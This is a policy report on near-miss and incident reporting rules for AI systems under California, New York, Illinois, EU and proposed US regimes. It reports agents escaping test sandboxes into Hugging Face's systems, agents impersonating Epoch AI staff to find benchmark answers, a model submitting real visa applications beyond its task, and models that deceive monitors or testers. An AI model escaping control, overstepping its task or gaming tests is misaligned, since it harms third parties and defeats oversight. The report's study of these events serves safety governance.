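# Reporting near misses in AI systems: what counts, how they are analysed, and who can bear the load

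## What a near miss is, and what current AI reporting rules cover

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because a safeguard held, someone stepped in, or the people involved were lucky. Near-miss reporting means recording such events and passing the records to someone who can learn from them, usually a regulator or an independent body. Airlines have done this for decades. Companies that build AI systems have mostly not had to, because the first AI incident rules, with a few exceptions, require reports only of harm that has already happened.

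In 2026 that choice began to look hard to defend. At several companies, AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, got out of their test environments and into other people's computers. In September 2026 GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Kara notes that the public learned of these events from independent researchers, the AI firms, companies that the agents had broken into and government evaluators. He takes this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting laws that several jurisdictions already had.

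### Hazard, near miss and incident

Suppose a company wants to test how well an AI agent finds security flaws. Engineers give the agent a practice target inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from affecting real systems. Halfway through the test, the agent tries to connect to a server outside the company. A network filter blocks the connection, and the test continues.

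Suppose the sandbox had a relay for downloading software packages, and the relay had an unpatched flaw. That flaw is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not any agent finds it. The attempt that the filter stopped is a near miss. If the filter had let the connection through, and the agent had broken into the server and copied its owner's files, the company would have had an incident, an event in which harm occurred.

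A safeguard is any layer that can stop an event from turning into harm, such as the filter, the sandbox, a program that watches the agent's actions, or an engineer who reviews them. A reporting threshold is the test that an event must meet before anybody has to report it. The company would have to report the blocked connection to the regulator under a rule about attempts to leave a sandbox, even if the server at the other end was switched off that day, but under a rule about serious harm to others it could keep the record in its own logs.

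An event can fall below a legal reporting threshold without being a near miss. If the agent had got through and the server's owner had spent a week cleaning up, that would have been an incident, because the owner was harmed. But where the law counts only deaths and billion-dollar losses, the company doesn't have to report either the break-in or the blocked attempt. The distinction is easy to miss when discussing the 2026 escapes, in which nobody died but outside companies did have intruders in their systems.

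The vocabulary is not settled either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) divides "incidents" into "harm events" and "near misses", and notes that no consensus definition exists. Legislators have added their own terms, "critical safety incident" in California and "serious incident" in the EU, and each covers only what its definition lists.

### California's SB 53

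As of July 2025 only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to the same paper. California followed that September, when the governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which most people know by its bill number, SB 53. It has been in force since 1 January 2026. The reporting duty falls on frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, later fine-tuning included. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that term covers four things:

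- unauthorised access to, changes to or removal of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model), where death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, where it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.

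"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

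Only the deception clause can apply when no one has been harmed. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The wording does not require the deception to succeed, so in principle a developer could have to report an attempt that its safeguards caught.

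In practice the clause is narrow. If an agent merely tries an outside connection and a filter blocks it, the agent has deceived nobody, and its developer does not have to report the attempt to California. If the agent had disguised the connection as a routine software update to get it past the monitor, that would look like deception against the developer. The exemption for evaluations might not apply, because a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test designed to elicit deception. The remaining question is whether one disguised and blocked connection demonstrates a materially higher risk of fifty casualties or a billion-dollar loss. The developer makes that judgment first, and if it decides the answer is no, it does not file a report.

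A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline covers harm that has not yet happened, but only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. The report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend the report later, and members of the public can also file reports.

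Very little of this reaches the public. The codified section, which CounselStack reproduces in full, exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services is only required to publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information to the legislature and the governor.

Another SB 53 requirement could reveal near misses indirectly. Large frontier developers, a category that depends on revenue, must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also publish safety frameworks that address, among other things, the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A series of blocked escapes might well affect a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk, but the developer would not have to describe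 any single event.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an overview for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) report that both laws shorten the reporting window to 72 hours and use essentially California's definition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, also gives 72 hours for New York. If Fischer and Presta are right about the definitions, the two laws will cover harmless events only through a deception clause like California's.

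New York nearly adopted a broader rule that would, in effect, have covered near misses. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 included four kinds of event short of critical harm, provided that they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm. Among them were a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the escape or theft of model weights, and the critical failure of technical controls. The agent that tried to reach an outside server might have been reportable under the first of these, even though the filter stopped it. Later amendments brought the definition into line with California's, and the test of increased risk now applies only in the deception clause, which also requires that the model deceived its developer.

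Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires American companies to report an agent's escape. A federal definition of a "control near-miss" is still only a proposal.

### The EU AI Act

The EU has two reporting duties, and both use the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. It covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because one of these outcomes must have occurred, the definition does not cover a case in which a filter stops an agent before it causes any of them.

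Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that assists in medical decisions. They must report serious incidents to the member state's market surveillance authority, usually within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone may have died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate, and the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 would bar it from changing the system in ways that could spoil the analysis unless it tells the authorities. Fines for failing to report run to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

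That draft guidance covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. If a system produces a wrong medical analysis and the patient is harmed only after a doctor acts on it, the provider must still report. The duty applies only if harm occurs. The Commission had planned to apply the guidance from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, moved the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. In practice, this presumably delays Article 73 as well.

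Article 55(1)(c) matters more for escaped agents. It binds providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the same companies that California treats as frontier developers. They must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The only deadline in Article 55 is "without undue delay". According to *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), the duty has applied since August 2025 and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

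### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines that phrase in days. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, and the Commission accepts following it as a way to show compliance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists the deadlines under the Code's Commitment 9: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The provider then updates the AI Office every four weeks, sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keeps the records for at least five years.

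Cybersecurity breaches are not among the outcomes listed in Article 3(49), but the Code sets a separate deadline for them and gives cyberattacks and the theft of model weights as examples.

The Code's reporting rules treat near misses as supporting information about serious incidents. A provider reporting a serious incident must include any patterns from its monitoring that it can reasonably connect to that incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses", though not necessarily in the initial report. In the running example, the company files nothing when the filter blocks the agent. If another agent gets through the same relay a month later and does serious damage, then, provided someone kept the log, the company includes the earlier attempt in its report on that incident.

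Signatories also have to consider near misses internally. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, identifies three measures that mention them. Under Measure 1.3, near misses can require a company to reassess its whole safety framework. Under Measure 2.1, they feed into its search for systemic risks, and under Measure 7.6 they can be grounds for updating the report it files on a model. Hennis counts these as the Code's only mentions of near misses, overlooking the one in Commitment 9, but he is right that signatories have to track much more than they have to report. The AI Act itself never mentions near misses.

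| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Time allowed | In effect | Reach without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 | Deception of the developer that shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Essentially California's definition | State authorities | 72 hours | Start of 2027 | Probably as in California |
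| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially California's definition | State authorities | 72 hours | Start of 2027 | Probably as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | None |
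| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incident, with a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches | As under Article 55 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Alongside Article 55 | Near-miss data connected to a serious incident |

### How the Hugging Face breach was classified

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the sandbox of an internal hacking test and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was an incident under the definitions above, because a third party's systems were broken into. According to GovAI, California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

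Their view is understandable. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is a kind of conduct SB 53 names, and they evaded their developer's control. But the harm was not on the scale the law requires, since nobody was hurt and no one has put the damage anywhere near a billion dollars. That leaves the deception clause, which would not cover the breach if the agents had not deceived OpenAI itself, or if the episode did not demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that "no breakout so far has clearly met that bar".

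OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but whether it had to is disputed, partly because people disagree about how serious the breach was. Fischer and Presta say Article 3(49) arguably would not cover it, since it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. They link that sentence to a Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, in which Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take the opposite position. They argue that this breach was reportable under the AI Act, and worry that future incidents may not be.

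The texts can be read either way. The words "directly or indirectly" support a duty to report, as do the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches in a Code that OpenAI has signed and the Commission guidelines that count such breaches as serious incidents. But the guidelines are not binding, as Fischer and Presta note, and the Code is voluntary. The Code can also be read as setting deadlines only for events that already satisfy Article 3(49), in which case no deadline applies to a break-in without serious damage. The argument for a duty looks somewhat stronger for a company that has signed the Code, but no court has ruled on it.

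OpenAI's other reporting decisions do not show a clear threshold for filing. It filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over, though Hennis finds it hard to fit that event into any of the four outcomes. The Commission confirmed the filing in early September but did not name the provision under which it was made. Hennis suggests that the Code makes such caution easier, because its signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Yet a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI sent no formal report on a separate security event, the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew of that event and was in contact with the company.

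The other part of the dispute is whether the AI Act applies to a model still under test. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, specialists doubt that the Act covers these escapes because it generally excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also report that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend. Andrš (2026), however, argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act.

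The Commission has taken a middle position. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes one of its officials as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this view, the Act would not cover an escape that a safeguard blocked, whatever the attempt revealed about the model, because nothing left the test environment.

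### The AI Office's inquiry

On 14 October 2026, Luca Bertuzzi's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported an EU inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and the AI Office asked both for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use their models. As of mid-October, the inquiry consisted of requests for information, with no finding of a breach and no sanction, though much of the press described it as an investigation. The public did not know whether the AI Office had sent simple requests or formal decisions.

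On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies more questions, this time asking how many escapes there had been, which had taken place in Europe and which models were responsible. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told reporters this in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that the Commission always starts by requesting information and could still open investigations. When asked, she said that the companies had reported their incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies themselves do not always know what their agents have been doing.

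## Three positions on who should have to report near misses

Anyone who writes a reporting rule has to decide whether it covers near misses and whether reporting them is mandatory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats these as separate parts of a system's design. Some people want the law to require near-miss reports. Others want the law to require reports of harm, with a voluntary, confidential channel for near misses. A third group wants a short list of legal duties and nothing broader, because they expect wide disclosure to cost a lot and provide little useful information.

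Most of the debate is about frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require anyone who trains a model above California's computing threshold to report incidents, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) want companies that deploy models to report incidents too.

### A legal duty to report near misses

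Kara's brief for GovAI starts from the Hugging Face breach. He writes that the voluntary investigations that followed it produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry, so other developers might never hear of the next failure, which could be just as revealing.

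Kara makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing actions to the agents that took them.
5. Specify which data frontier developers have to keep.
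6. Try out safe harbours, which are legal promises not to use a good-faith report against the company that made it.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and pass the lessons on to the industry.

The duty to report near misses does little without the other recommendations. When a network filter blocked an agent's outside connection, the first two recommendations would have required the company to report the attempt, even though it happened in a test. But if the company has deleted its logs, or can't tell which of several hundred agents made the attempt, an investigator has very little evidence to examine. And the report prevents nothing if the company then leaves the flaw in its software relay unpatched.

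*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) makes the clearest argument for requiring reports before harm occurs. Under California's deception clause, a company has to judge an event before reporting it, but often nobody can do that without the investigation that the report is supposed to prompt. Arnold and Llerena also point out that if a law covers only deaths and enormous losses, the government mostly learns what it would have found out anyway.

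They would instead ask which events are most likely to change what governments and the public believe about the risks. They suggest unexpected events, events that indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and events that expose a failure of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough for a report, but neither would have to be proven. They think the list can be fairly wide because state laws require such short reports. A regulator with limited rulemaking power could then adjust the list and drop kinds of event once people understand them.

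In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025), who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that each frontier developer write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat to national security. An incident would then be "any event which weakens a claim" in that document.

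Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't meaningfully help a technically minded person without security expertise to attack critical infrastructure. The developer then discovers that someone is using the model for guidance in attacking an electrical substation. The claim now looks false, so the developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours, whether or not the attack caused a power cut. The agency could examine the model and the company's documents to find the cause, and could order every developer concerned to change its procedures.

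Ortega justifies this by pointing to duties that other dangerous industries already have. In 2024 a nuclear operator notified the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a plant's secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor core would melt. Laboratories have to report an engineered organism's escape from containment even if nobody came close to falling ill. These rules also tell staff fairly exactly what to report. Ortega contrasts them with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which depends on whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. If an incident team learns that someone will use its model in an attack on a water treatment plant, it may not be able to judge this without a water engineer on call. A company with a national security case has done much of that analysis beforehand.

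He concedes that companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that an agency could review the cases before release. He leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. His scheme applies only to models that a company has released to the public, though he says the method could in principle cover internal use. Kara's second recommendation would cover internal use, which matters more after 2026 because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test.

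In Congress, Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act takes a similar approach. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Department of Commerce would designate models that pose significant risks, and their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity. This includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if they fail. Whether a blocked connection would count depends on thresholds that Commerce has yet to write.

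All these schemes depend on companies being candid in reports that the law requires them to write. When a filter blocks an agent, the only trace may be in the developer's own logs, and a regulator can hardly ask about an event it has never heard of. The company also decides what to record and how to describe it. Kara seems to recognise this problem, since he wants to try safe harbours alongside the duty to report.

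### A duty for harm and a voluntary channel for near misses

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies would have to file the reports, so they have an obvious interest in a narrow reporting duty, but they are also well placed to know what their engineers will write down for outsiders. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) came out in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach.

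The Forum bases its case on a distinction between incident reporting and information sharing. In incident reporting, a company notifies an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, and it depends on trust. A company will share less if doing so might bring a penalty or a lawsuit, or help a competitor. The Forum accepts that near misses can matter for safety, but thinks a voluntary system is generally better for sharing them.

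The Forum sees several dangers in requiring near-miss reports by law. If the definition is too broad, the number of reports could hide the few that call for action. If it is vague, each company will read it differently and the results won't be comparable. The Forum also argues that a broad duty could reduce what people learn. Suppose an engineer describes a blocked escape to colleagues at other companies, and that conversation triggers a duty to report it to the government. The company's lawyers will probably tell the engineer to stop having such conversations.

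Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information under an agreement made in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, threats against them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum calls the first year promising and reports concrete improvements at member companies, but it does not describe any of them. As of May, only members took part, and the Forum was still exploring how to include governments. A company might therefore use this channel to tell five competitors about a blocked escape, as evidence of a worrying capability, without telling any regulator.

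The idea came from outside the industry. In 2023 Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for reporting AI near misses, modelled on aviation's. He notes that most of what people know about AI incidents comes from the press, and that efforts to catalogue incidents rely on the same reports, which do not prevent anything. If a company explained how it had stopped a serious incident, others could use that information to prevent similar ones. Shrishak wants developers, designers and deployers to have incentives to share such explanations.

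A related argument concerns who should receive the reports. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an adviser to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations separates learning about new risks from imposing rules and penalties, two jobs that people tend to lump together as regulation. The institute, which the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident, does only the learning, through experts who inspect one another's plants. The adviser wants the large AI companies to build something similar. On this view, a company can be frank with the people who study its mistakes because they don't also fine it.

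The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, has proposed a national database for both mandatory and voluntary reports. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quotes Caroline Jeanmarie, the nonprofit's director of US AI governance, on how this might work. Companies would have to report high-consequence events, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. They could choose whether to report near misses and operational failures. Some near misses could still fall under the mandatory category because it includes threats. For example, a company might have to report that its model gave someone usable help with a weapon, even if nobody built the weapon.

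Jeanmarie argues that companies would gain from taking part, because no central collection of incidents exists and a company that can see several similar failures is more likely to find their common cause. She also expects a well-designed system to reduce the risk of litigation. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and one that had learned from others' reports and improved its product would have the documents to prove it. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) describe a hybrid system, which they first proposed in 2024, that would take mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

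American policy in late 2026 is closest to this position. In October three federal agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, issued voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents, under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The federal definition of a "control near-miss" comes from this document. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the reporting stage says companies should meet any existing legal duties and voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA.

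The agencies' terms don't depend on harm. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's oversight or limits on the task, whether or not they affect anyone outside. A control near-miss is an event that fell short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) applies the definition to an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident, whereas a definition based on harm could make it a near miss.

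The voluntary arrangement may not last. Hoefer also reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

There is some evidence that companies might volunteer the reports that matter. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs looked for benchmark answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, though no regulator had asked them to. But Neely attributes this to each knowing that the other would publish. That reason doesn't apply when a filter blocks an agent inside a developer's own sandbox, because no other party is involved.

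For this reason, some versions add pressure to report. Tsipursky's *AI near misses* proposes a public register for Australia in which organisations that report promptly and fix the problem would get credit, while those that suppress evidence would face stronger consequences. Regulators would receive fuller confidential reports, and the public would see standard summaries.

### Narrow duties only

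Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government. He objects to sweeping requirements for incident reporting, though not to all reporting. When Bloomberg Government asked him about the Future Society's database, he recommended a focused approach to critical incidents that involve "very specific capabilities". He said sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for the companies that build and use AI and would lead to the collection of unnecessary information. He accepts that such mandates are well intended, but says they can backfire and produce little that anyone can use.

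Thierer added that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits, and that a policy with that effect was unlikely to be adopted. Jeanmarie predicted the opposite about the same database. Both could be right, because in a lawsuit the records would help a company that had fixed the problems it found and hurt one whose managers had ignored warnings.

More broadly, Thierer worries about rules piling up. In his testimony to the House hearing *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, he warned that American developers risk being caught between overzealous European regulation and excessive state and local mandates. Incident reporting fits that description fairly well, because from 2027 a company with one serious event may have to meet several different deadlines in the American states and the EU. If each place also required near-miss reports, someone would have to check many more events against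 each definition. According to the R Street Institute, Thierer wants Congress to override state rules on frontier developers and models. A standing working group under NIST and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would deal with other conflicts between state and federal policy.

Trade associations made similar complaints about the state laws before they passed. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said that California's bill was "untethered to measurable standards" and that its "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" would add to companies' operational burdens. Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws* quotes him and reports that NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. That version of the act still covered several kinds of event short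 of critical harm. Lekas was objecting to a bill aimed at catastrophic risk, and he would presumably object more strongly to a duty to report blocked attempts.

Arnold and Llerena want broader duties, but they also raise what may be the best argument for caution. If a company has to report only what a risk assessment turns up, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a weak one or none. Near misses raise the same difficulty, because a developer that watches its agents closely will find and report more blocked attempts than a careless one, and so look less safe. Arnold and Llerena think that minimum requirements, along with anonymous and aggregated reports, can deal with this. Someone who shares Thierer's doubts might answer that each remedy is another rule to comply with.

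Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The policy framework behind it would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting. The outside evaluators who review each developer would have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk". Evaluators would therefore warn the government of some dangers before harm occurred, and developers would not have to report every near miss.

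The case for narrow duties assumes that serious events and companies' voluntary disclosures give enough warning. Thierer commented on the database in December 2025 and the trade associations complained earlier that year, so they weren't responding to the 2026 escapes. Those escapes don't settle whether this assumption is right, because some became public without any near-miss duty and nobody can count any that stayed private.

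### Four questions on which they part

People in this debate often use "near miss" to mean different things. For Tsipursky, it can be a recruitment tool that marks down applicants from one group until somebody notices. For the federal agencies, it is an agent that nearly gets past its controls. Ortega is concerned with whether a company's written claim still holds. Depending on the definition, a reporting duty might produce a handful of reports or cover much of the software in an office. Until someone says what counts, it is hard to know whether Thierer and Kara disagree about a particular event.

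Hoefer and Thierer do disagree about whether anything can be learned from near misses. Hoefer expects a collection of reports to show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which events look alarming in tests but seldom lead to harm. Thierer expects the reports to contain little useful information. Their value could well depend on the event. The thousandth report of a filter blocking a crude connection attempt, as intended, may add nothing. But an agent that got past the filter and happened to find the server switched off has exposed a real weakness.

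A near-miss report also contains a judgment about something that did not happen, which raises the question of who can be trusted to make it. The company knows its systems best but also has the most to lose. Kara wants independent investigators for the serious cases. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume the analysis of causes is finished will produce premature and unreliable reports. Matias and Zhang write that the training of some models rewards them for misleading testers and investigators, a problem aviation never had, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise it.

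Near-miss reports also create work for whoever has to read them. Ortega hopes a clear threshold will keep the agency from chasing false alarms, and Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for events that don't need a quick response. The Forum fears that a broad definition would make the useful signals hard to find. Neither the Forum nor Arnold and Llerena estimate how many reports a near-miss duty would generate.

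## How a near-miss duty widens the scope of reporting

When legislators add near misses to a law that covers only harm, they widen its scope in more than one way. Most obviously, the law then also covers events that might have caused harm, such as a break-in that failed only because the server was switched off.

The duty also tends to spread from released products to models still in training, under evaluation or in use only inside the company. A law could cover near misses only in released products, as Ortega's scheme does, but the 2026 escapes happened in tests, and American law has few rules about tests. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a rule specific to its sector. A definition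 written for released products may not suit tests, because testers often weaken a model's safeguards on purpose and try to provoke bad behaviour. A rule that would lead to a few reports a year about a released chatbot could require reports on much of an ordinary week's testing.

Scope also depends on how many safeguards must fail before a report is required. A harm-based rule covers only events that got past every safeguard. A near-miss rule might also cover events that the last safeguard stopped, or extend further back, even to those the first one stopped. American nuclear rules cover events far short of harm. Ortega describes a duty to report any event that could have caused a fault in the backup system that removes leftover heat from a reactor, even if the system kept working and nobody needed it at the time. If the early safeguards stop most events, as engineers intend, extending a rule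 back by one more safeguard adds more events than the previous extension did.

### Why possible harm is hard to check

A death, a stolen file or a repair bill usually leaves evidence outside the company that caused it, such as hospital records or the account of a server's owner, which an inspector can check. Possible harm leaves no such evidence, so to decide whether a blocked connection could have caused harm, someone has to choose which safeguards to imagine failing. If only the network filter had failed, a monitor behind it might still have shut the agent down. If both had failed, the agent would have reached a server that may or may not have had a weakness. Two careful engineers can agree on everything in the log and still disagree about the near miss because they imagined different failures.

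Harm-based rules also require judgment. People disputed whether the Hugging Face breach was "serious" under the AI Act even though they could examine its effects. Schmitz-Berndt (2023) argues in *Defining the reporting threshold for a cybersecurity incident under the NIS Directive* that a wider duty makes compliance easier. Under the EU's first cybersecurity directive, a company could say that it had struggled to establish whether the harm from an incident was significant, but it can't use that excuse if incidents that might cause harm also count.

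She is right that the wider duty removes one question, but it adds another, which is whether a harmless incident was "capable" of causing serious disruption. Her own paper notes that the newer directive gives no guidance on this. The new question is also harder for an outsider to check, since a regulator who doubts the company's answer has to work out again what could have happened.

### Open wording: "could have"

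The simplest definition of a near miss is something bad that could have happened but didn't. The European Union (2022) used this kind of definition in its second cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which applies to organisations in fields ranging from public administration to waste management. Article 6(5) defines a near miss as an event that "could have compromised" data or services but "was successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". This includes events that a safeguard stopped and events that caused no harm through luck. The article sets no minimum probability for "could have", and it does not specify which facts to imagine differently when judging what could have happened.

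In 2020 the European Commission proposed requiring companies to report any significant cyber threat that "could have potentially resulted in a significant incident". Schmitz-Berndt recounts that the European Parliament's lead negotiator, Bart Groothuis, objected that companies might find it impossible to know whether a threat could have done so. He also thought that medium-sized and large companies could face tens or even hundreds of significant threats a day. Parliament wanted to require reports only of incidents that had caused harm.

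The final directive is a compromise. Companies must report a significant incident if it has caused, or is "capable of" causing, severe disruption or considerable damage. Reporting near misses and threats is voluntary. The distinction depends on whether anything was compromised. A company may have to report an intruder who gets into its systems and leaves without doing damage, but if a firewall keeps the intruder out, the event is a near miss and the company can choose whether to report it. NIS2 therefore uses its most open-ended wording only for voluntary reporting, where misreading it has no consequences for the company.

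Germany had already gone further. Its law on critical infrastructure required reports of significant incidents that might cause a failure, and these could include attacks that the defences had stopped. The notes accompanying the law made this workable by giving examples. Operators did not have to report everyday spam, common malware that a standard virus scanner catches, or ordinary technical defects. An incident could be significant if handling it took extra staff or outside help, and operators were also supposed to consider whether a report could warn others in time. The authority received 419 reports in the year to May 2020, so broad wording does not have to lead to an excessive number of reports.

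### Tests of probability

A narrower definition requires harm to have been likely. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". This includes two aircraft missing each other by a few metres, but not a mechanic replacing a worn part on schedule. Someone still has to estimate the probability, but requiring it to be high excludes most of the events that an open definition would include.

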